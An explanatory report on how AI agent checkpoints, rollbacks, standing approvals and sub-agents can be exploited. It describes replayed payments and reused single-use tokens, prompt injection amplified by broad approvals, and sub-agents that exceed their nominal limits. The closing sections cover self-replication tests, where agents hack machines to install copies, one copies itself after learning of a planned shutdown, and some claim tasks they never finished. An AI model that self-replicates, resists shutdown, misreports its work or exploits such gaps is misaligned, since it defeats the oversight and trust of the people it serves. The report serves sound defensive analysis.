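Checkpoints in Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and Cline, a coding assistant, mainly save files. Hermes copies the project folder before it changes a file, leaving out files larger than 10 MB. On rollback, it removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both.

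E2B rents out isolated cloud machines for agents. Its snapshots save the whole file system and memory, including any running programs. One snapshot can start any number of new machines, so anyone allowed to use it has a form of replication authority.

Even E2B's snapshot covers only the machine itself. Restoring any checkpoint leaves the bank, the mail service and the suppliers' order books unchanged.

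Framework documentation also differs on whether a restored run repeats finished work. CrewAI's documentation states that it won't, while the guidance for LlamaIndex Workflows is to make earlier work safe to repeat. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks with fixed inputs and no language model, and found that CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph 1.2.9 didn't repeat finished work after a pause for a person's answer, but did after a crash, even though its database already contained the result. The pydantic-graph framework couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a step, which prevents duplicates. Developers get no warning of these differences when they move a payment workflow from one framework to another.

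### The $500 transfer

The clearest example of the danger comes from a short paper of March 2026, *ACRFence*, by Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026):

1. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The framework saves a checkpoint before the transfer.
2. The agent generates a unique reference number and sends the request. The bank pays.
3. The agent asks a receipt-confirmation service to confirm the payment. Bob controls this service, and it returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent.
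4. The framework automatically restores the checkpoint, which contains no trace of the transfer.
5. The agent requests the transfer again, with a new reference number. The bank finds no earlier payment with that number and pays another $500.

Bob can repeat the crash, and each round earns him another $500. The bank's records show a series of ordinary transfers, each with its own reference.

Banks and payment companies use reference numbers to prevent this kind of mistake. If a caller doesn't know whether a request went through, it resends it with the same number, and the bank recognises the repeat. Zheng and colleagues argue that the scheme fails with language models because they write slightly different requests each time. This can happen even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding in the graphics chips varies between runs.

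That explanation is correct but probably too narrow, because an ordinary program that drew a random reference after its checkpoint would also pay Bob twice. The more basic mistake is to let the agent make up the reference. If the payment tool calculated it from the invoice number, the restored agent would send the same reference and the bank would spot the duplicate. The agent would still have to supply the right invoice number, and invoices paid in instalments would need a further rule, but the change is simple to make.

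Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on Claude Code, a coding agent, using the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that checked reference numbers. A duplicate payment occurred in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten trials without a restore. The 95% confidence interval for the attack's true success rate runs from about 69% to 100%. The difference between the two groups is convincing, but the experiment covers only one model and one simulated bank, and a real bank might well question two identical payments to Bob within a minute.

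Duplicates also happen by accident. Zheng and colleagues collected problem reports from users of 12 agent frameworks, including repeated charges after retries in n8n and repeated emails from CrewAI. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The reports don't measure how common the problem is, because popular frameworks get more reports.

### A single-use approval that works twice

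In the second attack in the same paper, an employee rewinds an agent deliberately. The employee first asks the agent to delete a customer's data after a legitimate privacy request. The agent gets a manager's approval as a token that should work only once, and deletes the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval, so it has the token again and no record of using it, and tells it to delete a different customer's data.

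Whether an agent restored from a checkpoint can reuse a spent token depends on the server. A stateless server, which checks the token's signature but keeps no record of earlier uses, accepted the token again in both trials. When the server kept its own list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. Two trials are very few, but the result follows from the design, because a valid signature looks the same on the first use and the second.

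A narrower token would also have helped. The plywood token in the Drift discussion stated what the agent could buy. Similarly, an approval that named the first customer could not have been used for the second. Such an approval would not have stopped the agent from repeating the same action, such as ordering the same forty sheets twice. A five-minute lifetime would protect against someone who rewinds the agent the next day, but not against automatic crash recovery, which takes seconds.

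An approval can work twice even without a rollback. Khan paused a LangGraph workflow to wait for a person's answer, then had several processes deliver that answer at the same time. In 36 of 40 configurations every process carried out the approved action, and the rate never fell below 93%. If the purchasing manager clicked "approve" twice and two servers picked up the clicks at the same time, the company could get two deliveries. When the answers arrived one after the other, LangGraph acted only once.

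Khan found a different fault in LangGraph's feature for branching from an earlier checkpoint. When a run paused to ask a question, he answered "yes", then returned to the same checkpoint and answered "no". In all five versions he tested, LangGraph stored the "no" but acted on the "yes" again. If a manager approved an order and then went back to refuse it, the order would still go through.

### Five ways for a correct restore to go wrong

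In all these cases the framework may restore every saved byte correctly. Wu and colleagues explain the failures through what they call execution continuity, meaning that the facts an agent relies on after a restore must still belong together. They list five ways to break it, illustrated here with the purchasing agent:

1. *Incomplete coverage.* The checkpoint omits something the agent needs. Its notes record that somebody checked the quote-conversion script, but the script is in a folder outside the checkpoint and is now a different version.
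2. *Inconsistent checkpoint.* The restored parts come from different moments. The task history is from after a price comparison, and the quotes are from before it.
3. *Outside mismatch.* The world has moved on. The notes list a supplier as approved, but the company dropped that supplier on Tuesday.
4. *Different replay.* The agent repeats a step and gets another result. It now prefers a different supplier, while the manager's approval was for the first.
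5. *Unrecorded effect.* The agent did something after the checkpoint, and the restored state contains no record of it. The $500 transfer belongs here.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated three attacks in which a genuine decision no longer matched the situation it was made for. In Hermes, the agent's state still recorded a passed security check after the files had returned to a version that had not passed. In Cline, the restored task was meant for a test mailbox, but the mail service had since switched to a real one. In LangGraph, an approval to pay was restored without the record of the payment already made under it.

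They then ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of the five systems (1,735 runs in all), restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run, and counted the runs in which each failure appeared.

| System | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent checkpoint | Outside mismatch | Different replay | Unrecorded effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
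| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All runs | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

E2B's zeros in the first two columns make sense because it saves the whole machine at one instant. Hermes and Cline restore files and conversation separately, so the two often don't match. The systems save at different times, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading the table as a security ranking. Their explanation of CrewAI's zero for outside mismatches is puzzling, because they attribute it to checkpoints at the start of a task but elsewhere describe saving after each completed task.

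The large percentages can overstate the security risk, because Wu and colleagues counted a difference as security-relevant if it could make the task fail or change its outcome, which includes plenty of ordinary unreliability. The low figure for unrecorded effects understates the risk, because most of the benchmark tasks involve local files and databases, with few payments or emails to duplicate. For an agent that places orders all day, the last column could be the most important.

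They also built an attack on each of 30 of these failures, assuming that the user had installed a malicious skill. All 30 attacks worked, which suggests that many of the failures are exploitable under that assumption.

### Approvals that outlast their context

Rollback returns an agent to an earlier state but does not reverse changes in the outside world. A similar problem arises when an approval stays in force while the files and tasks around it change. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the use of such an approval in an attack "residual-authority replay."

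Coding agents usually ask before they run a risky command, and many offer an option such as "always allow". Zhang and colleagues read the source code of eight such agents and found that four turn this answer into a rule that later commands can match. They then measured how many actions that would normally need approval ran without a prompt after 64 ordinary tasks.

| Agent | What the stored rule contains | Actions no longer needing approval |
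| --- | --- | --- |
| Goose | The name of the tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The name of the command | 84% |
| Codex | The opening words of the command | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after a single task. In Gemini CLI, permanently approving "chmod 644 note.txt", which changes who may read one file, approves the chmod command for any file. Codex's rules are narrower, but it stores them in a file that applies to all of the user's projects and doesn't record why the user agreed to them.

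Zhang and colleagues tested how much this helps an attacker by simulating broad approvals like Goose's on 508 prompt-injection cases from AgentDojo, a standard test set. After 64 ordinary tasks, the attacks succeeded in 35.1% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 27.9% with GPT-4.1. They almost never succeeded with Llama 3.3 70B and never with Claude Sonnet 5, because those models rarely attempted the harmful action. Without earlier approvals, the rate was zero for every model. The models didn't generally attempt more harmful actions as approvals accumulated. Gemini's attempts fell by almost half, but more of them went through without a request for approval.

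The result was zero partly because the simulation blocked every action that lacked approval, as if the user always refused. Real users will sometimes click "allow" without reading, so the old approvals probably add less than 35 points in practice.

Limiting each approval to the same action on the same file, account or recipient greatly reduced the attacks' success rate, to at most 3.9%. Tying each approval to its task reduced the rate to zero, but meant asking the user again every time.

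Zhang and colleagues also tested the real Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose on 55 cases in which the approved command stayed the same but something it depended on, such as a program or library, had changed. Old approvals raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. In the two cases where the attacker had replaced the contents of an approved script, the increase was 30 points for Codex and 90 for Goose. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show why matching the exact command isn't enough. The purchasing agent's manager might approve "run convert_quotes" in April, and the rule would still match in June even if the script's contents were entirely different.

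In all of these failures the credentials were genuine and held by the right agent, which counts against the view that workload identity is sufficient. The fencing used in migration would not have helped either, because the restored agent is the current instance. The specialists who hold that view could fairly reply that repeated requests are an old problem with known solutions, and Zheng and colleagues trace their attacks to a classic problem in recovering computer systems. But somebody has to install those solutions outside the agent.

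### Recording spent approvals outside the checkpoint

The simplest remedy is to store the list of used approvals where restoring the agent can't change it. With the plywood token, number 7f3a91, it would work like this:

1. The agent sends the order and the token to the procurement system.
2. The procurement system looks for 7f3a91 in its own database.
3. If the number isn't there, the system adds it and accepts the order as one indivisible operation.
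4. If the number is there, the system refuses.

After a rollback the agent holds 7f3a91 again, and the fourth step stops it. The third step has to be indivisible because, as Khan found, if two processes both check before either writes, both will find nothing and both will place the order. His fix for LangGraph, which developers have to turn on, makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before it runs any step. In each of ten repetitions, the fix let one process through and refused the rest, including when the processes ran on separate machines.

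Restoring the server from a backup can also make used tokens valid again. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored a snapshot. If the procurement system restored Monday's database, its list of used tokens would omit any used since that backup. Short token lifetimes limit the damage, because an expired token fails whether or not the list includes it.

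### Returning the recorded answer or declaring a fork

A list of used tokens doesn't help with standing permissions. The purchasing agent is allowed to place orders under €2,000 without asking, so it can order the same plywood twice without reusing any approval. Preventing that requires a record of what the agent did.

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, an effect broker: a program between the agent and its tools that would check each protected action before it takes effect. During the first transfer to Bob, it logs the amount, the recipient, the reference number and the bank's reply. When the restored agent asks to send $500 to Bob again, a small language model compares the request with the log. It should ignore differences in fields that normally change, such as the reference number, but not in those that express intent, such as the recipient.

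If the requests mean the same thing, ACRFence returns the bank's recorded reply without sending a new request. The agent continues as if it had just paid, and Bob receives the $500 only once. If the agent tries to pay Carol instead, ACRFence blocks the request, shows the earlier entry and requires an explicit fork with a new branch identifier. If the agent is about to reuse a spent credential, ACRFence warns it first.

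Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but have not built the defence. The comparing model could mistake a new request for a repeat, or a repeat for a new request. If the user owes Bob a second $500 for another invoice, the model might treat that payment as a repeat and return the old reply. The second invoice would then go unpaid while the agent's notes recorded it as settled. A fixed rule that compares invoice number, recipient and amount would avoid the guesswork for payments, but every tool would need its own rule. A branch identifier also doesn't determine how much the new branch may spend.

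An agent can also crash after sending a request but before anyone records the result. Wu and colleagues tested whether changing the order of these steps would solve the problem. They built 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and caused a failure between the action and the record. When the workflow acted first, recovery repeated the action in 90 of 96 cases. When it recorded first, recovery skipped an action that had never happened in 93 of 96. Changing the order clearly doesn't remove the problem, though the test didn't measure how often crashes occur between the two steps.

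*Agent libOS*, a prototype by Zhang (2026), handles the gap by treating the outcome as unknown. It records the intended action, reserves the permission for it, and checks everything again. Then it sends the request and records the result. If it crashes after sending, it marks the result as unknown when it restarts. It can then ask the outside service for a receipt, if the service supports that. Otherwise it leaves the matter for a person and never resends the request automatically. The furniture maker would avoid double orders this way, but some plywood might not arrive until somebody checked the queue.

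### Checking again before acting

Some failures involve no repeated action. In the Cline attack, the agent changed the wrong mailbox because the selection had moved since the checkpoint. The remedy is to recheck, just before the agent acts, whatever its decision depends on. Agent libOS does this immediately before each outside call, rechecking the agent's permission and the call's declared conditions, such as the state of the target.

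Rechecking is harder when the saved state is vague. In their runs, Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references whose meaning depends on when they are read, such as "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). If the purchasing agent saves a note to accept "the current price", that price may be €45 a sheet on Monday and €52 on Thursday. Wu and colleagues recommend saving the actual value.

For old approvals, Zhang and colleagues suggest storing the facts the user relied on and asking again when one of them changes. An approval for "convert_quotes" could include a fingerprint of the script's contents, so that an edited script would need a new approval. They leave open how to choose those facts. The script may use libraries that update every week, and the user won't want to be asked about every update.

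Another approach is to end the permission when the job ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, which gives a coding agent temporary handles for the resources it needs and cancels them when that part of the task closes. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to use a permission after closure, while a comparison system with the same permissions but no cancellation allowed all ten. Ten attempts are again very few, and they mostly confirm that the mechanism works as designed. PORTICO also depends on someone defining in advance when each part of the job is over.

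### Agent libOS and the revoked grant

The remaining question is which permissions a copy made from an old checkpoint should have. Agent libOS never takes the saved list at face value. When someone starts a fork, it keeps only those saved permissions that the source agent still holds and that the current task allows. In Zhang's words, a fork "cannot resurrect a revoked grant". For a fork that the furniture maker starts on Thursday from Monday's checkpoint, the rule works out as follows:

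| Permission saved on Monday | What has happened since | Does the fork get it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the quotes folder | Nothing | Yes |
| Read the supplier database | The manager revoked it on Wednesday | No |
| Email a supplier, until Tuesday | It expired | No |
| Buy one saw for up to €6,000 | Nothing, and the agent has not used it | No |

In the last row, the fork gets no permission to buy a saw because the original agent still has permission to buy one, and a copy of that permission would allow two. The fork's computing allowance likewise comes out of what the running agent has left. The protocol that treats every restored agent as a new generation serves the same purpose.

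The evidence for the rule is thin. Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks, and the complete system allowed no unauthorised actions among 119. With the fork rule switched off, it allowed one among 120. This shows that the rule made a difference in one scripted case, but not how it would fare against an attacker looking for ways around it. Zhang also says that Agent libOS is not a strong sandbox and controls only actions that pass through it, so a program with another route to the machine could bypass the rule.

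By default, Agent libOS keeps its record of current permissions in a local database. If the furniture maker ran it on a rented machine and restored a snapshot of the entire machine, that record would presumably return to its Monday state too. Wednesday's revocation would be gone, and the fork would get access to the supplier database after all. To prevent this, the company would have to keep the record of revocations on a separate machine that it doesn't restore with the agent.

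## Coding agents whose sub-agents inherit full authority

Agent libOS is a research prototype, but widely used coding agents also start new instances, called *sub-agents*, to handle parts of a job. A programmer might ask OpenAI's Codex to check a change for security holes, bugs and unreliable tests, and Codex would start one sub-agent for each. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, current releases have this feature switched on, but Codex uses it only when the user asks. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found that Aider works alone by design, whereas Claude Code lets sub-agents start their own sub-agents.

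In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how much these sub-agents can do in Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. They listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file, deleting a file outside the project folder or deploying a new version of a program. They then read the source code and ran operations in a controlled environment to work out which people and agents could cause each outcome in each of 13 configurations of the three tools.

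### Who has to take part

Chen and colleagues explain their method with the example of a bank that owes a client compensation. The outcome is the money reaching the client's account, so a request or approval alone doesn't count. In bank A, the case handler has no access to payments, and nobody else can pay. In bank B, the case handler can pay directly. In bank C, the case handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer can only approve one.

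A *minimal sufficient coalition* is a group that can bring about the outcome but would fail if any member left. In bank B, this is the case handler alone. The case handler and the receptionist could also pay the client together, but that group isn't minimal because it doesn't need the receptionist. In bank C, the only minimal sufficient coalition is the case handler and the reviewer.

Three measures follow from these coalitions:

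- *System Authority* is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all.
- *Authority Separation* is the number of participants an outcome needs at minimum, averaged over the outcomes the system can bring about.
- *Principal Authority* is the score of one participant. For each outcome, Chen and colleagues take the smallest minimal coalition that includes the participant. They give 1 point if the participant is alone in it, 1/2 if it has two members, 1/3 if it has three, and nothing if there is no such coalition. The score is the average over the whole list.

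With the payment as the only outcome on the list, the banks compare as follows:

| | System Authority | Authority Separation | Case handler's score | Reviewer's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank A | 0 | Undefined | 0 | No reviewer |
| Bank B | 1 | 1 | 1 | No reviewer |
| Bank C | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Codex has a mode called "Ask for approval". In this mode, its main agent can bring about 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and another 279 together with the user. The remaining two, which involve changing a password and activating a group in an already open session, are out of reach. The main agent's score is therefore:

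(318 × 1 + 279 × 1/2 + 2 × 0) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 = 0.764

The user scores 139.5 / 599, or 0.233. In "Full Access" mode, the main agent can bring about all 599 outcomes alone, so its score is 1.000. Codex gains only two outcomes in this mode, far fewer than the name suggests. The bigger change is that 279 outcomes no longer need the user.

### Replication and separation

If bank B hires a second case handler with the same access to payments, either handler can pay the client without the other. Chen and colleagues call this *authority replication*. Both handlers score 1, because the scores measure what each participant can do and aren't shares of a fixed total.

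At bank C, the payment fails without the reviewer, and the case handler's score drops from 1 to 1/2. Both banks have two employees involved in payments, but only bank C has *authority separation*, meaning that the two must act together.

Most of the sub-agents in the study replicate the main agent's authority:

| Tool and mode | Main agent's score | Sub-agent | Sub-agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
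| Codex, Ask for approval | 0.764 | Spawned assistant | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 1.000 | Spawned assistant | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 0.896 | General | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, Build | 0.896 | Explore | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 0.527 | Generalist | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 0.527 | Codebase Investigator | 0.115 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 0.527 | CLI Help | 0.000 |

In Codex, a sub-agent gets a new identity but keeps the main agent's permissions, working folder and approval settings. Its approval requests go to the same user or reviewer, and the main agent does not decide them. A user can define a sub-agent that may only read files, but OpenAI states that a new sub-agent receives any permission choices the user made during the session, even if the sub-agent's own file sets different defaults. A user who switches to full access mid-session would apparently extend it to later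 sub-agents too.

OpenCode's *Agents* describes the Explore sub-agent as searching and reading "without editing files". In the version that Chen and colleagues examined, Explore couldn't use the editing tool, but it could run shell commands, which can also change files. It could therefore bring about all 537 outcomes that the main agent could, without help from another agent. An earlier page of OpenCode's documentation explained that a sub-agent uses its own permissions, "not a restricted copy of the parent's permissions".

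In one respect, Explore even had more freedom than the agent that started it. The main agent had to ask the user before using the built-in reading tool to read the keys in a project's .env file, but Explore did not. Telescript's permit rules would have prevented a child agent from having more freedom than its parent.

OpenCode's Plan mode has a similar problem. Its main agent can't edit ordinary project files with the editing tool, but it can run shell commands and start a sub-agent that is allowed to edit. Plan mode can therefore produce the same 537 outcomes as Build mode, with one participant each. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes shell access, which cuts the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

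Gemini's two specialists do have limited authority, because they have few tools. The Investigator can only read and search, which covers 69 of the 599 outcomes (11.5%). CLI Help can only look things up in the tool's documentation. But these limits depend on someone having written a short list of tools. According to Gemini CLI's *Subagents*, a custom sub-agent without such a list inherits every tool from the main session.

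In the study, authority is separated mainly where a user or a reviewing model has to approve an action. In Gemini's Yolo mode, which rarely asks the user, adding a model reviewer lowered the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468. In Codex, a reviewing model called Guardian can replace the user. Guardian's approval is necessary for 279 outcomes, but it can also bring about 134 outcomes alone. Codex configures Guardian as read-only, and most of those 134 outcomes are reads, but one is rolling back an unfinished database transaction.

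### How far to trust the scores

The score gives equal weight to 599 chosen outcomes, so returning a file's lines in reverse order counts as much as deleting a folder outside the project. A low score therefore doesn't mean that an agent is harmless, because a single read can expose a password. Chen and colleagues treat equal weights as a convention for comparison and allow other weights. The furniture maker would need a different list of outcomes anyway, because its agent orders plywood rather than building software.

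The scores also measure what is possible, however rarely it happens. Explore, for example, may go for months without changing a file. The researchers supplied the approvals themselves, so the scores don't distinguish users who click "allow" without reading from careful ones. They acknowledge this and cite an Anthropic report that people accept most permission prompts.

If Chen and colleagues missed a way to reach some outcome, the true System Authority could be higher than they reported, and the true Authority Separation of the outcomes they found could be lower. They tested August 2026 versions of the three tools, with mostly default settings and, for Gemini, no sandbox (a barrier around what commands can reach). Later versions may well differ. But the main result about sub-agents doesn't depend on small differences in the scores, because Explore matched the main agent on every outcome.

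### When a second agent is a check

An extra agent is a check only if the action can't go ahead without it. As an invented example, suppose malicious documents mislead the purchasing agent in 2% of its jobs. If a reviewer must approve every order and misses a fifth of the bad ones, 0.4% of jobs end in a bad order. If there is instead no reviewer, and six helpers each do one job and can order alone, the chance of at least one bad order across the six jobs is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. A single agent doing the six jobs in turn would have the same chance, so the helpers save time without adding a check.

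The 0.4% figure holds only if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If both use the same model and read the same misleading quote, they may well make the same mistake. It also matters who controls the reviewer. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a security company's preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, that components under one party's control count as one. By their test, a second component isn't a separate check if the party controlling the first can change the second's rules, supply all the input it accepts, disable it or bypass it. A purchasing agent that starts its own reviewer and writes the reviewer's instructions is close to approving its own orders. An agent's permission to start other agents should therefore not include starting its own reviewers.

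Giving a sub-agent all of its parent's permissions doesn't allow anything the parent couldn't already do, but it wastes an opportunity to give the riskiest part of a job less authority. An attacker whose malicious web page misleads Explore can use shell commands, whereas one who misleads the Investigator can at most make it read files and return a false report. The main agent might believe that report, so some danger remains, but the attacker has to mislead two agents instead of one.

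Giving each sub-agent its own identity, as the workload view recommends, would help an auditor find out which one deleted a file, but would not stop any of them from deleting it.

### A rule for starting sub-agents

The furniture maker's agent starts three helpers before the trade fair. A written rule could limit how many helpers there are, how many levels deep helpers can start other helpers, how long they last and which outcomes are permitted. The coding agents already have settings for some of these limits.

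| Limit | Rule for the trade fair | Closest existing setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | Three helpers in total | Codex keeps at most six agent threads open at once by default |
| Depth | Helpers may not start helpers | Codex allows one level by default, and Gemini CLI never allows a second |
| Lifetime | Until 18:00 on the last day of the fair, or until the main agent stops | Gemini CLI stops a custom sub-agent after 10 minutes or 30 turns by default |
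| Permitted outcomes | Read the supplier notes and add quotes to one table | OpenCode can deny everything and then allow listed actions |

An agent can close one helper and start another, so a limit on how many agents run at once doesn't limit the total number started. The total also multiplies with depth, because helpers can start helpers of their own. If every agent may start three helpers, one level allows three in total, two levels allow 12 and three levels allow 39.

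An agent's permission should expire at a fixed time, so that the agent can't extend it by starting successors, as Telescript's rules seemed to allow. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, prevents this by requiring that a sub-agent's permission expire no later than its parent's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents may keep running unseen after somebody terminates the agent that started them. The signal to stop should therefore reach them too.

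Permitted outcomes are the hardest part to write, and naming tools isn't enough. The rule "May not use the editing tool" would have left Explore as powerful as before. "May not change any file except the quotes table" is better, but the sandbox or the file system has to enforce it for every tool. OpenCode's example of a read-only reviewer is sensible because it denies both editing and shell commands.

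*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for such rules that a program can check. Each grant names its holder, purpose, permitted kinds of data, operations and destinations, how many further levels of delegation it allows, and whether it has been revoked. When an agent starts a helper, the helper's purpose, data, operations and destinations must fall within the parent's, and it must have fewer levels of delegation left. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant that descends from it. A monitor outside the language model checks each action that moves data. The format has no field for the number of helpers, and the prototype leaves out expiry times, so expressing the trade-fair rule would require adding both.

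In their tests, two models that had read malicious instructions proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every one. In a longer, multi-turn test, the monitor reduced leaks from 84% to 20% of runs. Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that a monitor that ignores the content and amount of data can't prevent leaks to a destination that the rule allows and an outsider can see. For example, a helper that may email suppliers about prices can tell one of them the highest price the company would accept.

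A helper may also need a permission without needing to pass it on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions" that govern which permissions an agent may grant to others. The main agent could then let a helper email suppliers without letting it pass that permission on.

The company could test its rule with a small version of Chen and colleagues' method. It would list perhaps twenty outcomes that matter, such as placing an order, changing a supplier's bank details or reading the highest acceptable price, and check which of them a helper can bring about alone. If the helper can do anything the rule doesn't permit, there is still a way around the rule. The rule covers only helpers started through the program that enforces it, so it wouldn't stop an agent with unrestricted shell access from copying its own files to another machine and starting them there.

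## Self-replication tests and rules on who may authorise a copy

How far an agent can get by copying itself to another machine depends on what it copies, because the files are small but the language model that reads them usually runs on somebody else's computers. People use "self-replication" for at least three operations, which need quite different things:

| Operation | Resources | Permissions |
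| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the agent's files | A little storage | To read the agent's folder and write somewhere else |
| Starting another instance through a hosted model | A small computer, an internet connection and a model account | To start a program, plus a credential that the model's provider accepts |
| Copying model weights to new hardware | Tens or hundreds of gigabytes of storage, and usually a powerful graphics processor | To read the weights, and to install and run programs on the new machine |

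The furniture maker's purchasing agent uses a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers and answers requests over the internet. A copy of the agent's folder does nothing until somebody connects it to a model. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that such a copy still depends on a server that nobody has copied. If the provider shuts that server down, the original and the copy both stop working.

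A copy that includes the weights has no such dependence, but the weights are harder to move. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 28 GB in a common format, and larger models take up several times that. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay, notes that most of the worry about self-replication has concerned weights, and gives their size as one reason they are hard for models to steal. An agent that copies only its character and files doesn't have this problem.

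### RepliBench

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for these abilities. *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four capabilities and tests each separately, using 20 families of tasks. (AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.) The tests ran in a closed environment with simulated banks, shops and cloud companies where possible.

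| Capability | Example task | How the models did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud company | Well on websites and payments, but no model passed the identity check |
| Obtaining weights | Get a model's weights out of a protected system | Poorly against more realistic defences |
| Replicating onto new machines | Set up copies that can do the same task again | Weaker |
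| Persistence | Keep control of a network of machines | Weaker, with trouble setting up lasting copies from scratch |

AISI tested seven leading models. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, or 9 of 20 when AISI counted only the hardest versions of the tasks. Each score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds only 7% of the time would score above 50% if its attempts were independent. This measure suits an attacker who can keep trying better than one whom a single failed attempt would expose.

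The identity check imitated the ones banks use to verify customers. A model that can't pass it would have trouble opening an ordinary bank account without a person's help. This obstacle may not last, since AISI expected scores to improve substantially with newer image generators. Lasting access is a different problem, because a copy must keep working after the machine's owner starts looking for it.

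The scores could also be too low. Some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and some refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

AISI tested the parts separately because a model that can't do a necessary part probably can't replicate. But a model that can do every part might still fail to put them together. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and that two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. AISI still considers models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. Models were best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping access to them. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds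 that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model would try to replicate unprompted.

### The Fudan study

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process at once. They define self-replication as an AI system creating, without human help, a separate running copy of itself with the same functions on a device it has access to. They built agents from 32 language models, almost all of which have weights that anyone can download, and gave each agent ten attempts.

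Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once. The two best succeeded in seven of ten attempts, and one with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since seven successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 40% to 90%.

The main criticism is that the testers supplied most of the access. The task description contained the login details, and a server then provided a new machine with a suitable graphics processor and basic software. The agent still had to work out which files it consisted of, move them, find some missing software and start everything in the right order. This takes some skill but is closer to a system administrator's routine work than to an escape. No agent had to earn money, pass an identity check or hide from anyone.

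The criticism makes the study weak evidence that an agent could spread across the internet against everyone's wishes. It matters less for persistent agents, because many of them already have this kind of access. If the purchasing agent's login to the company's cloud account also lets it rent more machines, the agent has roughly the access the Fudan agents started with.

In most of the trials, the testers also told the agent to copy itself, so the results show only what an agent can do when instructed. Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on another task learned of a plan to shut it down and copied itself without an explicit instruction. These cases are more relevant to authorisation, but the researchers designed the scenario to see whether an agent would do this.

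### Tests in 2026

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research required agents to break into the target machine before installing a working model there, a step the Fudan study did not require. Their reported success rates exclude runs in which the model refused, so the last column below gives rates that include those runs.

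| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success when the model didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Claude Opus's score rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. Strictly speaking, only the Qwen models replicated themselves. Refusals also offer less protection with Qwen because, as AISI notes, people can cheaply remove them from models with public weights.

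In a separate demonstration, a single instruction led a Qwen model to copy itself, and successive copies extended the chain to three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using machines in four countries. Such chains are still fragile. With the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. With one attempt per step, a chain would reach the third copy about once in a thousand tries, though an attacker could retry each step.

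The targets were easy because each had a single known type of weakness, no defences, and a powerful graphics processor that an ordinary web server wouldn't have. The experiment shows that models can now complete the whole sequence, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed against a company that monitors its network.

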